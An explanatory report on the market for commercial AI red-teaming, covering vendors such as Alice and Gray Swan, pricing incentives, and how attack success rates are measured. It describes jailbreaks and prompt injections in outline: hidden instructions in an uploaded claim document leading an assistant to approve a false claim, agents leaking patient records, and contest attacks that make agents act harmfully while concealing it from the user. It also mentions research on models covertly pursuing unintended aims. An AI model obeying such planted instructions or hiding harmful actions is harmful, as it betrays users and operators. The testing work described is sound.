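# Commercial red-teaming vendors and the market for adversarial AI testing

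## What commercial red-teaming firms sell and who buys it

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it, with its owner's consent, to find out how it fails. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy, and computer security adopted it long before chatbots existed. An AI red team might try to get a chatbot to explain how to commit a crime or to disclose another customer's records. Two kinds of attack are very common. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes.

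Vendors now sell red-teaming as a service, as software or as access to testers. Their customers include frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They also include governments and enterprise buyers, which are businesses that build or deploy products on top of someone else's model. The company being tested usually chooses and pays the tester, an arrangement known as auditee pays, which raises the persistent question of whether the tester can be independent and thorough.

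### From private exercise to product category

Commercial red teaming of AI has a short history. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's use of outside testers to the 2022 launch of its image generator, DALL-E 2. OpenAI ran these exercises itself. It chose the experts, decided which version of the model they saw, and described the results in a system card, the report a developer publishes at release about a model's abilities, risks and tests. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, officially defined red teaming (roughly, as structured testing for flaws, often in collaboration with the developer) and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines. By November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues listed organisations that specialise in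 red teaming among the usual sources of outside testers, along with individual experts, academic groups and public contests with prizes.

Demand meanwhile spread from the few companies that train models to the many that build on them, and the volume of testing outgrew what people could do by hand. Microsoft's in-house team wrote PyRIT, an open-source framework, for that reason. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) lists it with seven other tools from large and small companies. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026* in 2026. In *Three Landscapes, One Security Shift*, written for the vendor Straiker, Modalavalasa (2026) says it was the first landscape OWASP had devoted to red teaming.

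*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes AI red teaming as a field without consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria, and repeats the worry that some exercises are more for show than for reducing risk. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, raised the question of what red teaming covers at a workshop. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* says that participants generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods and acknowledged that it has no best practices yet.

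### An engagement from scoping to retest

An insurer might want to put a claims assistant on its website, using a model rented from a frontier developer. The developer has already tested the model, but the Japan AI Safety Institute points out that a secure model does not make the system around it secure. This assistant also reads documents, queries a customer database and perhaps approves payments, so the insurer hires a vendor to test the whole system. The institute divides this work into 15 steps. NeuralTrust (2026), a vendor, summarises an OWASP manual that it contributed to, whose eight phases follow much the same course.

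The two sides first agree on the scope, which covers which system to attack, which harms matter and what sort of attacker to imitate. The insurer will probably care about leaked medical records and fraudulent claims, and very little about biological weapons. Natural language allows endless variation, so no team can try everything, and the scope limits coverage, which is the share of a system's real weaknesses, or of the relevant kinds of risk, that a test reaches. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* compares this to a bank that hires people to test its security. Lockpicks help them test the building, but employees who notice them grow suspicious, which spoils any attempt to talk a way in, so a bank that equips its team for the wrong test ends up with false confidence.

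The contract needs care because the vendor may see confidential data and will attack a working system. The Japanese guide recommends terms on confidentiality and security measures, a ban on subcontracting, audits where necessary, and a clause on liability for problems the exercise causes. Testers also want protection, because they can be sued for attacking a system without clear permission. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (rewards for people who find security flaws), offered a standard text to provide this protection. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that organisations adopting it promise not to take legal action against good-faith AI researchers and grant them limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service.

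Testers' access to a system largely determines what they can find. Black-box testers know nothing about the system's internals, white-box testers know them well, and grey-box testers have partial knowledge. The results also depend on which version they test. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing a model without safety measures can show a developer the base level of risk, but such a model behaves differently from the product customers will get. A live system has all its real defences, including the monitoring that catches abusive users, but it is already available to the public.

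Testers then write scenarios and carry them out. For the insurer, one scenario might have a claimant upload a document with hidden instructions that lead the assistant to approve a false claim. Automated attack tools generate attacks, send them to a system and grade the replies. They get through known attacks quickly, while people can adapt to what they see, as a real attacker would. Some vendors also use AI agents, which write new attacks towards a goal and occasionally find a route the experts missed. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests running automated tools first and then having skilled people test the system. It warns that tools alone assess the risk of a prompt and miss the risk to the whole system.

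A person, a rule or another model must grade each reply. Language models may answer the same input differently each time, so an attack that failed during the test can succeed a week later. The institute therefore advises testers to set the criteria for success and the number of repetitions in advance, and to keep logs. Some outputs cannot be graded by rules. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, used HackerOne to pay people for finding harmful images that its AI could generate, and several people might submit different images for the same offence. According to HackerOne, Snap looked at every image and paid the bounty for the most realistic one, with bonuses for others whose data it fed back to its model.

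The vendor's report lists the scenarios and, for each success, describes the attack, the response, why it counted as a success, the likely damage and whether the operator noticed. Under the Japanese guide, the managers of the tested system check this report for factual errors. They then write the final report themselves, adding the impact on the business and a repair plan. Afterwards, the testers can rerun the recorded attacks to check the repairs. The guide asks for attack planners who are independent of the managers, but the managers still find the budget, hire the outside firm and write the final report. The vendor is therefore more independent during the testing than at the start or end of the process.

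A report of no successful attacks is also limited evidence that a system is secure. The guide warns that real attackers may still succeed where the team failed, since they do not share its limits on time and money.

### What an attack success rate counts

The main result of many engagements is the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attacked goals, that the grader counts as successful. If testers pursue 100 forbidden goals and the grader counts 15 as achieved, the rate is 15%.

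Attack success rates are hard to compare because studies count success differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates usually give the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attempts that succeed, and that studies allow different numbers of attempts per goal. One published comparison of two jailbreak methods reported rates of 89% and 31%, but the first method had 392 responses per goal to choose from and the second had one. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that the model grants once in a hundred tries therefore has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

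They also ran their own test on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. They asked it 160 supposedly harmful questions without a jailbreak, up to 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. Repeated asking had a success rate of 83%, close to the 88% that the best jailbreak in an earlier study reached on the same model, though that study used a different grader.

Grader errors also change the reported success rate. The expected reported rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the grader labels correctly, and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on each of two systems truly succeed half the time, and the grader labels about 80% of the replies from each system correctly. The reported rates can still be 60% for one system and 46% for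 the other, for instance if TPR is 90% and FPR is 30% on the first, against 76% and 16% on the second.

Buyers can learn little about which product is safer by comparing attack success rates from two vendors unless both disclose their goals, their number of attempts and their grader's errors. Red teaming can still be used to search for examples of weaknesses, because one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever the rate.

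### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark puts the same fixed set of questions to every model and compares the scores. Red teamers change their questions in response to what the model does, so they can find failures that nobody had written a question for. OpenAI's testers discovered that the voice version of GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. The company then built an automated evaluation to watch for this, as developers often do with failures that red teams find by hand. Red teaming is harder to distinguish from capability testing, which asks what a model can do at all, and CSET notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably.

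Penetration testers look for ways into networks, software and accounts. *What Is AI Red Teaming?*, an explainer from the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that penetration testing examines infrastructure while AI red teaming examines behaviour. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes a similar distinction for outside reports, covering security flaws but excluding red teaming of the company's models and complaints about the content of their answers. Alice's *Pen Testing vs. Red Teaming* warns buyers that a clean penetration test gives them only a partial view. Alice sells AI red teaming, but the warning is sound. The two kinds of testing overlap once a model can query a database or call an administrator's tools, because manipulating the model then becomes a way of breaking in.

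An audit is an outside check of a company's claims and practices against a standard, with a stated conclusion. A red team may have no such standard, and its report is mainly a list of failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, separates adversarial testing from work that comes closer to auditing: re-running a developer's tests, checking whether they measure what the developer claims, and examining the reasoning used to conclude from the results that a model is safe. Both count as third-party evaluation, meaning testing by an organisation other than the developer, paid or unpaid. A vendor hired for adversarial testing may do only that. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* explains that regulators therefore can't assume a red-teamed model is safe.

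### Sellers and buyers

Vendors sell four main products. One includes guardrails, which are filters or monitors that block a model's harmful inputs or outputs.

| Product | What the buyer gets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expert engagement | Specialists attack one system for a set period and report | Irregular, Apollo Research, IBM X-Force Red |
| Tester pool | Many people attack by hand, for wages or prizes | HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Gray Swan, Scale AI |
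| Automated attack tool | Software for repeated tests, often after every update | Promptfoo, Humanbound, HiveTrace Red (open source) |
| Platform with guardrails | Attack tests, plus filters for daily use | Alice, Straiker, CalypsoAI |

Frontier developers mostly buy expertise they lack. The Frontier Model Forum sees particular value in outside testers for highly specialised or classified subjects, and says few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely. It names METR, which studies whether models can carry out AI research on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR is a research non-profit, so it is better described as an evaluator than a vendor. Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities, is a commercial company.

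Developers also pay for large numbers of testers. In 2025 Anthropic used HackerOne to open a set of safety defences to public attack, in a challenge with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a single universal jailbreak. Data-labelling firms such as Scale AI entered the business with large workforces already writing and rating examples for model training. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers who spend their days with violent or hateful material can be harmed by it, and that those who see a model early may gain an advantage in their own research or business.

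Enterprise buyers need more routine testing. Most of their systems are still fairly simple customer chatbots, staff assistants and internal document search tools, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*. Security consultancies sell to these buyers by extending their existing services. IBM's *Evolving red teaming for AI environments* describes how its X-Force Red team combines data science and AI red teaming with conventional penetration testing. Bug-bounty companies have also added AI red teaming, which HackerOne lists separately from its penetration tests, continuous bounties and timed challenges. The tester pool for one customer can be quite small, as in the Snap exercise, which used 21 researchers from around the world.

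Such customers want different things from the results. The Taiwanese firm CyCraft tests models against standards and financial regulators' guidelines and delivers compliance reports, according to OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, an online directory of suppliers. Customers for that service presumably want a document to show a regulator as well as a list of flaws. In the interview study *Organization Matters* (2025), two people at outsourcing firms described their job as simulating attacks to detect technical risks, while a risk manager saw the work as content moderation done in advance. The risk manager's view fits the history of Alice, a former content-moderation firm that now bases its tests and guardrails on what it calls the world's largest dataset of adversarial material.

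The start-ups mostly sell software. Humanbound offers continuous attack testing for AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. Straiker sells one product that attacks agents and another that blocks their unsafe actions. Modalavalasa argues for continuous testing because an agent's tools and data change after release, which makes the results of a quarterly test out of date. The argument is sound within limits, and it also supports selling tests by subscription.

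Government purchases of red teaming are the hardest to trace. Governments publish guidance, as Japan's institute does, and some provide free tools, such as Inspect, the evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute. They also create demand through laws, above all the EU's AI Act. There is less evidence that they buy red teaming themselves. AI CERTs' *AI Security Testing Drives Commercial Red Teaming* reports that NIST used 51 outside testers in a pilot of its evaluation programme, but the article is unreliable on other figures and omits who supplied the testers and on what terms.

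Nobody has a reliable count of red-teaming vendors. OWASP's directory has 39 entries under red teaming, alongside 145 for generative AI and 84 for agents, but OWASP says the directory is neither complete nor an endorsement. The 39 include free software and omit some firms that sell red teaming but are listed under other headings, such as Alice, Straiker and CalypsoAI. *AI Systems Security Market to Rise from Zero to Nearly $8 B* (2026), a press release from the market-research firm Dell'Oro Group, reports nearly 60 vendors across the whole business of securing AI systems, where red teaming and validation together form one of five categories. Other articles have repeated that number as if it described red teaming.

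Red-teaming vendors are hard to judge from the outside. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relied on interviews with 22 practitioners partly because companies often do this work in confidential settings, where researchers cannot watch. Buyers have the same difficulty before they sign, and OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* is meant to help them. According to Help Net Security's account of the criteria, good signs include attacks over several turns of conversation that the buyer can reproduce, new findings, and human checks on anything severe. The warning signs are a stock library of known jailbreaks passed off as original work, a promise of complete coverage, and a score that the vendor cannot explain.

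## Alice: how a former content-moderation firm earns money from testing AI

Alice, which has headquarters in New York and Tel Aviv, tests models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere. Noam Schwartz and three co-founders started it in 2018 as ActiveFence. Its first customers were social networks and other platforms, which bought systems for detecting fraud, extremist propaganda, disinformation and violent content. Its staff had to track how hostile users changed their methods to get past each new defence. According to Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m*, the company realised after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 that the same knowledge could help protect AI models, whose developers needed a systematic way to find out how people might misuse them.

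Alice's content moderation and AI testing work share a dataset, Rabbit Hole, in which its analysts logged the attacks and harmful material they saw on real platforms. Its researchers now turn those records into tests for models. The data is proprietary, so outsiders can't check the company's claims about its size. Records of how people actually disguise fraud may plausibly give testers ideas they would not otherwise have had. They are probably less helpful for testing AI agents, because much of what can go wrong when a model uses a company's internal tools has no counterpart on a social network.

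According to CTech's *ActiveFence*, a page of dated headlines, the firm raised $100 million in July 2021 at a valuation of over $500 million, and laid off 22 people, or 7% of its staff, in March 2025. It took the name Alice in January 2026, when it had about 350 employees. Schwartz said then, in CTech's *ActiveFence rebrands as Alice, shifting focus to AI model security*, that the company didn't need to raise money, but it raised $140 million seven months later.

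### The August 2026 round and the revenue behind it

Alice (2026) announced the round on 25 August and put its total funding at $280 million. The investment fund Apax Digital led the round and will take a board seat. Alice did not publish a valuation, and press reports conflict. Dina (2026), in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*, compares three reports: Schwartz told Bloomberg that the round valued the company at close to $1 billion, Calcalist reported $700 million to $800 million, and Globes reported $800 million. Some of the gap may come from whether the figures include the new money, since a company worth $800 million before it receives $140 million is worth $940 million afterwards. At the lowest figure, Alice's value had grown by less than 40% in five years.

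Alice also said that it was approaching $100 million in annual recurring revenue, which is the yearly value of the continuing contracts a company holds at a given moment. This figure can differ from the revenue in audited accounts, and a private company has some freedom in what it includes.

The $100 million covers the whole company, including the older moderation work. For the AI business alone, Alice reports only that it grew more than 500% over two years, to more than six times its earlier size. AI's share of the total can't be calculated from that growth rate. If the AI business brought in $2 million two years ago, it now brings in a little over $12 million, about an eighth of the total, but if it started at $10 million, it now brings in over $60 million, more than half. The AI business also includes guardrails, so testing accounts for a smaller share than AI as a whole.

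Alice's customer list doesn't show how much of its revenue comes from AI work either, because some customers may also buy moderation. Alice, then called ActiveFence, advertised its red teaming for Amazon's Nova models, and it also tests Google's models. Ynetnews' *Israeli-founded Alice raises $140M to stop AI from going rogue* lists both companies, along with Meta and TikTok, among the platforms that use Alice's technology to protect their users. Explaining the new name, Schwartz told CTech that Amazon, TikTok and governments had asked for technology to protect their users, and that revenue "from this direction" had grown. Grove Ventures' *Alice Rebrands From ActiveFence to Become Core Safety Layer for AI*, an investor's summary of that interview, treats the remark as a sign of demand for AI security, but it could equally describe moderation. AI work probably brings in a substantial share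 of Alice's revenue, given the new name and the investors' interest, but the public figures don't show how much.

Alice's claim to work with 8 of the 10 leading AI labs is also hard to interpret, because "working with" a lab could mean attacking its models for months before every release or doing a much smaller job. The company names a few of the labs, and Dina reports that Schwartz cited confidentiality when Bloomberg asked which models Alice had tested.

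A job advert suggests that Alice depends heavily on a few customers. On Built In NYC's vacancies page, *Alice (Formerly ActiveFence)*, the firm seeks a manager for "8-figure enterprise accounts". Taken literally, that means each account is worth at least $10 million, though it is unclear from the advert whether this is per year or over a whole contract. If it is per year, losing one such customer would cost Alice about a tenth of its recurring revenue, which gives it a clear reason to keep its largest customers happy.

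The announcement also shows how a seller of AI security can select its evidence. Alice cited the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the finding that even well-defended models can still be broken at a high rate, with new attacks emerging faster than defences. SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026) gives a compatible summary of the same report but includes an improvement that Alice left out: harmful outputs have become harder to obtain, although simple tricks such as rewording a request or breaking it into parts still work.

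### Tests for developers and tests for enterprises

Alice's first line of AI business is testing before release. Its researchers write malicious prompts and set tasks for agents, looking for jailbreaks, prompt injections and behaviour the developer did not intend. The developer uses the results to harden the model. This work takes a lot of skilled labour, and more than 150 of Alice's roughly 400 employees are researchers. An ActiveFence advert on InterviewPal, a jobs site, lists prompt engineering and data annotation among the key skills and asks for experience with jailbreaks and knowledge of particular regions. An attack that works in one language or political setting may make no sense in another, so each new market needs people who know it. There are few frontier developers to sell to, and if Alice really works with 8 of the top 10, most further growth has to come from selling more to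 the same customers.

Alice sells enterprise buyers a software package called WonderSuite. A buyer first writes its own policies. The insurer from the previous section might forbid its claims assistant to discuss one customer's claim with another, or to approve payments above a certain sum. The testing tool, WonderBuild, then uses simulated attacks to check whether the assistant follows those rules, and a guardrail, WonderFence, monitors the assistant while customers use it. Alice tells buyers that WonderBuild fits into their existing automated release pipeline and that WonderFence works alongside their existing calls to a model without a redesign. The package also produces records for boards and regulators. In one enterprise partnership, described in Ynetnews' *Alice, Lovable partner to test AI coding systems for security flaws*, Alice tests Lovable's AI coding systems for security flaws.

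The enterprise line scales better because Alice can sell the same software and attack library to each new customer at little extra cost. Far more businesses also deploy models than train them, and the deployed systems change often enough to need repeated tests. Eric Levine of Apax Digital adds that the product improves with use, because real attacks become tests, the tests improve the guardrails, and the behaviour of live systems is used to improve both.

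That growth still costs money. Schwartz told CTech in January that he needed salespeople and product managers, and part of the new funding will go to sales. The software costs little to provide to more customers because they share most of the tests. But the insurer's worst weakness may lie in the unusual way its assistant handles payments, and finding it may still take a specialist, whose hours Alice can sell to only one customer at a time.

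SentinelOne, a listed cybersecurity company, also invested in the August round. As Dina points out, it now holds a stake in a firm that sells to the same buyers. Alice has not published the size of the stake, which may be small, but an enterprise that asks both companies for a quote should know that SentinelOne profits if Alice succeeds.

### What vendors charge and what each price rewards

Vendors charge in five main ways. A buyer can pay a fixed fee for one test, subscribe to software for a year, or pay for each test run. If payment is per finding, testers earn money only for weaknesses the buyer accepts. Some vendors give away a basic tool and charge for a fuller version.

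Some prices are public on cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy software through their cloud provider. Alice put its guardrail on Amazon's marketplace in July 2025, according to its *Real-Time AI Safety Now Available on AWS Marketplace* (2025). AWS Marketplace's *Real-Time Guardrails* lists the price as $500,000 for a 12-month commitment but tells buyers to contact ActiveFence for actual pricing. At that price, 200 customers would bring in $100 million a year, but list prices are a poor guide to what buyers pay. AWS Marketplace's *Protect AI The Platform for AI and ML Security* lists the red-teaming tool at $1 a year, which must be a placeholder for a price the vendor negotiates privately.

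Small vendors' listings are more informative. *HiltLock AI Red-teaming* on AWS Marketplace costs $500 each time a customer starts a test run, and the customer can cancel at any time. The subscription for another product there covers a fixed monthly number of automated attacks on the buyer's agents and checks on their models, and buyers pay extra for anything beyond that. *Tumeryk Gen AI Security Studio (SaaS)*, also on AWS Marketplace, offers a free trial before a paid contract. Four teams shared $55,000 in Anthropic's HackerOne challenge, which gives some idea of the sums involved in payment per finding.

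The insurer's claims assistant illustrates what each pricing model rewards. Suppose the assistant has 20 serious weaknesses, though nobody knows the number, and the insurer has $60,000 to spend. A team of specialists, which costs the vendor $10,000 a week, would find 12 weaknesses in the first week, 4 more in the next two weeks and 2 more in the three weeks after that, leaving 2 undiscovered. The figures in this example are invented, except for HiltLock's price of $500 per run.

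| Pricing model | What the insurer buys | What earns the vendor most |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-fee engagement | One expert test for $60,000 | Stopping after a week |
| Annual subscription | A year of automated tests for $60,000 | Renewals, with little expert labour |
| Usage charge | 120 runs at $500 each | More runs |
| Payment per finding | Up to 20 weaknesses at $3,000 each | Reporting the 12 easy ones |
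| Free tool with paid tier | A basic test at no cost | Showing the need for an upgrade |

Under the fixed fee, the vendor keeps $50,000 if it stops after one week, $30,000 after three weeks and nothing after six. The insurer would struggle to notice the difference, because a report listing 12 serious weaknesses looks thorough to anyone who doesn't know about the other 8. Vendors have reputations to protect, but the fee still rewards a short test unless the contract specifies the days of work and the methods.

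Payment per finding has a similar effect for a different reason. The first week earns the team $36,000 for $10,000 of labour, but the next two weeks would earn only $12,000 for $20,000 of labour, so the team stops after the first. The insurer could change this by paying more for severe weaknesses. If the 4 harder ones expose medical records and it offers $10,000 for each, the extra two weeks earn $40,000 and are worth doing. However, testers aren't paid unless they find something, so a well-defended system is unattractive to them. The insurer also saves money every time it rejects a finding, so both sides need clear rules on what counts as one.

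With a usage charge, checking a repair costs $500 instead of $10,000 for another week of specialists. But HiltLock charges when a run starts, whatever the run finds, so it earns twice as much from two shallow runs as from one deep run. The insurer, by contrast, is tempted to save $500 by skipping the test after a small update, even though small updates can break things too.

With a subscription, neither side has to think about the price of one more automated run. But an expert's time reduces the vendor's margin, so the vendor will prefer attacks that software can repeat. A customer may not renew if the tests never find anything, or if they produce long lists of problems that its staff can't fix, so the vendor has some reason to report a manageable number. A free tool spreads quickly and lets a buyer see real results before paying, but the vendor earns nothing until the buyer wants something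 the free version lacks.

None of the five payment models ties payment directly to the share of weaknesses found, because no one can count the ones a test missed. An insurer with $60,000 to spend might do best to split it among automated tests after every update, a few weeks of expert work with the hours set in the contract, and a bonus for severe findings.

### HiddenLayer and the money for runtime protection

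Other investors were funding runtime protection, which means monitoring and controlling AI systems while they are in use. HiddenLayer (2026), a security company in Austin, Texas, announced a $100 million round on 2 September, eight days after Alice's announcement. Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, reports that the company will use the money to extend its runtime protection, including for AI agents that write code. Automated red teaming is one of four parts of HiddenLayer's platform. The others defend running systems, check models and components from outside suppliers, and track how well a customer's AI systems are secured. Alice plans to spend its $140 million more broadly, on testing, guardrails, the Rabbit Hole team and sales.

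Zenity, which secures the AI agents that businesses deploy, had raised $125 million a few weeks earlier. According to Fortune (2026), the company would not disclose its valuation or whether it makes a profit. SoftBank, one of its backers, also uses its product. The three companies together raised $365 million in about a month, and none of them sells only red teaming.

Investors probably prefer guardrails to testing because a guardrail handles every request for as long as a product runs, so the vendor can charge for it continuously, while a test ends. This preference could lead vendors to sell red teaming cheaply as a feature to attract guardrail customers. Basic tests would then be easier to afford, but vendors would also have a reason to look hardest for the problems their own guardrails can block.

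### Why market forecasts are weak evidence

Technavio's *AI Red Teaming Solutions Market Analysis, Size, and Forecast 2026-2030* (2026) forecasts that the market for AI red teaming will grow by $6.69 billion between 2025 and 2030, at 25.1% a year. These figures imply a market of about $3.2 billion in 2025 and $9.9 billion in 2030, since B × (1.251^5 − 1) = $6.69 billion, where B is the market's size in 2025.

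The starting size is hard to reconcile with the vendors' known revenue. Alice says it works with most of the leading labs, yet its recurring revenue from all its products is under $100 million, or about 3% of $3.2 billion. Even counting Alice's moderation and guardrail revenue, the market would have to contain more than 30 companies of its size. The estimate is even harder to reconcile with Dell'Oro Group's forecast, which puts the whole market for securing AI systems, including red teaming, at nearly $8 billion. The two firms may define their markets differently, but on an ordinary reading Technavio's figure for red teaming alone is larger than Dell'Oro's figure for the whole market.

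Technavio lists 20 key companies, including Google, IBM and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, but not Alice. Red teaming is a small part of what Google and IBM do, so the estimate depends heavily on how much of their revenue Technavio assigns to it. The free summary does not explain this, and the list of products counted in the market is in the full 297-page report, which Technavio sells. The summary also gives a second figure for the market opportunity, $8.73 billion, without explaining how it relates to the first. It names no source for other figures, such as the claim that testing costs some organisations 75% of their original training budget.

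Research firms also have a commercial reason to forecast growth, since vendors and investors buy their reports and can use a large number in presentations. Technavio may still be right that demand is rising, as the August and September funding rounds also suggest. But its dollar figures need much more support, because Alice's case shows that even a vendor's revenue may not indicate how much customers spend on testing.

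## Gray Swan and Cisco: attack competitions, leaderboards and published jailbreak results

Published attack results are better evidence of how well a vendor attacks AI systems than revenue or funding, because outsiders can at least ask how the vendor got them. Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, gets many of its results from public competitions in which hundreds or thousands of people attack many models at once. Cisco, the networking company, got its best-known result in January 2025 by trying 50 harmful requests on DeepSeek R1, a newly famous Chinese model, and several of its rivals.

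### How Gray Swan's competitions work

Gray Swan started out red teaming for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to Informa Connect's *Gray Swan AI*, a sales description for a trade event. That work led it to build the Arena, a website where the company says more than 12,000 people attack models. Gray Swan also sells Shade, an automated attack tool, and Cygnal, a guardrail against attacks.

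Gray Swan's largest documented competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Entrants attacked AI agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). In one setting, attackers tried to make an assistant with access to medical records disclose another patient's file. Entrants could type their attacks into the chat or hide instructions in material the agent would read. Gray Swan concealed the models' names and added new targets every week.

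Gray Swan's official contest page, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, lists Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as sponsors of the $171,800 prize pool. Google DeepMind and Anthropic seem to have joined during the contest, judging by Gray Swan's *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors*. Gray Swan awarded prizes for the most successful attacks, for speed and for being first to break a particular model. It paid 161 people, and the top ten also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute.

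Almost 2,000 people took part, so only about one in twelve won money. Together they made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The prizes came to less than $3 per successful attack, not counting any fee the sponsors paid Gray Swan to run the event. The price per finding can be this low because most entrants compete for practice, reputation or a small chance of a prize.

Automated systems graded the attacks first, and experts from the British institute and its American counterpart handled appeals. Entrants presumably appealed only when the grader had rejected an attack, so appeals could correct missed successes but would not remove attacks the grader had wrongly accepted.

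The successor is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a recurring contest about hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week round with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) reports the same prize pool for the first-quarter 2026 round and lists its sponsors as the British institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind.

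The new contest made success harder in one respect, because an attacker had to get the agent to do something harmful without showing any sign of trouble in its reply to the user. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. Gray Swan set the pass mark at 7 based on its experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

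### One competition, several success rates

The 2025 competition can yield at least three attack success rates. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%. Zou and colleagues instead divide by user sessions, which can evidently contain several attempts, and get 12.7% overall (5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for hidden instructions). The rate by target behaviour is 100%, because entrants got every model to commit every kind of violation at least once.

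The later contest calculated success per attempt, and its overall rate was 3.2%. Most of the difference between that and the 27.1% for hidden instructions in 2025 could come from Gray Swan's change of denominator, so the lower rate doesn't show that agents became much safer. The models, scenarios and definition of success also changed. Chouldechova and colleagues say success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each measures its own quantity accurately. The rates from these two contests don't meet the first condition.

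Even within one contest, the apparent gap between two models depends on the measure used. The most and least robust models in the later contest compare as follows.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of 37 scenarios broken at least once | 35% | 100% |
| Share of a later set of proven attacks that worked | 2.5% | 45% |

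Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable when measured by the share of attempts that succeeded, but less than three times as vulnerable when measured by the share of scenarios breached. The share of scenarios matters more to a company that could lose a great deal from a single breach. The share of attempts is more useful to a company whose agent reads thousands of outside messages a day, most of them harmless and a few from attackers who will not try for long.

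Comparisons between models in the same contest are fairly sound. Every model faced the same rules and grader, and Gray Swan gave each entrant a differently ordered list of disguised names, so nobody could target a particular company. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers. However, entrants chose where to spend their time, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. A single attack template, with a few words changed, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Gray Swan also graded each attack only once, and some attacks failed when it reran them on the same model.

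The results apply to models rather than finished products. Attackers could see the conversation before the injected text and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which a real attacker usually would not. Gray Swan asked developers to turn off their guardrails and ran most models without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

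The developers' involvement raises doubts about the contest's independence. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, Meta helped to develop the scenarios, and staff of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI co-wrote the paper. Anthropic's models did best, but there is good evidence against favouritism. The disguised names and programmed checks left little room for it, and Claude models had also done best in 2025. Amazon also helped with the design, yet 51% of the proven attacks later succeeded against its Nova 1 Premier.

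A developer that helps to choose scenarios could unintentionally favour ones that are familiar to its models, and this advantage is harder to rule out. Attacks succeeded least often in the coding scenarios, at 2.5% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for agents using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may resemble what the models saw in safety training.

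### From winning attacks to system cards

Gray Swan turned the winning attacks of 2025 into a benchmark called ART. For each pair of model and scenario, it kept up to five attacks that also passed a stricter grader, leaving 4,700 attacks. It then ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. A single attack broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks, the rate approached 100% for most models.

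Gray Swan keeps the leaderboard private so that developers can't train on the attacks and criminals can't copy them. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company about what is in the test. It was more open with the later contest, publishing the test environments and 95 attacks on Qwen, a Chinese model. None of those attacks worked on a closed model. It gives partner developers the attacks on their own models and on open models, and shares everything with the British and American institutes.

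Developers therefore receive training material from a contest that their next models will enter. This is good for security, which is the contest's purpose, but it makes a better score harder to interpret. The model may have become more robust in general or just learned to resist the attack style of Gray Swan's regular entrants. New scenarios in each round reduce this problem.

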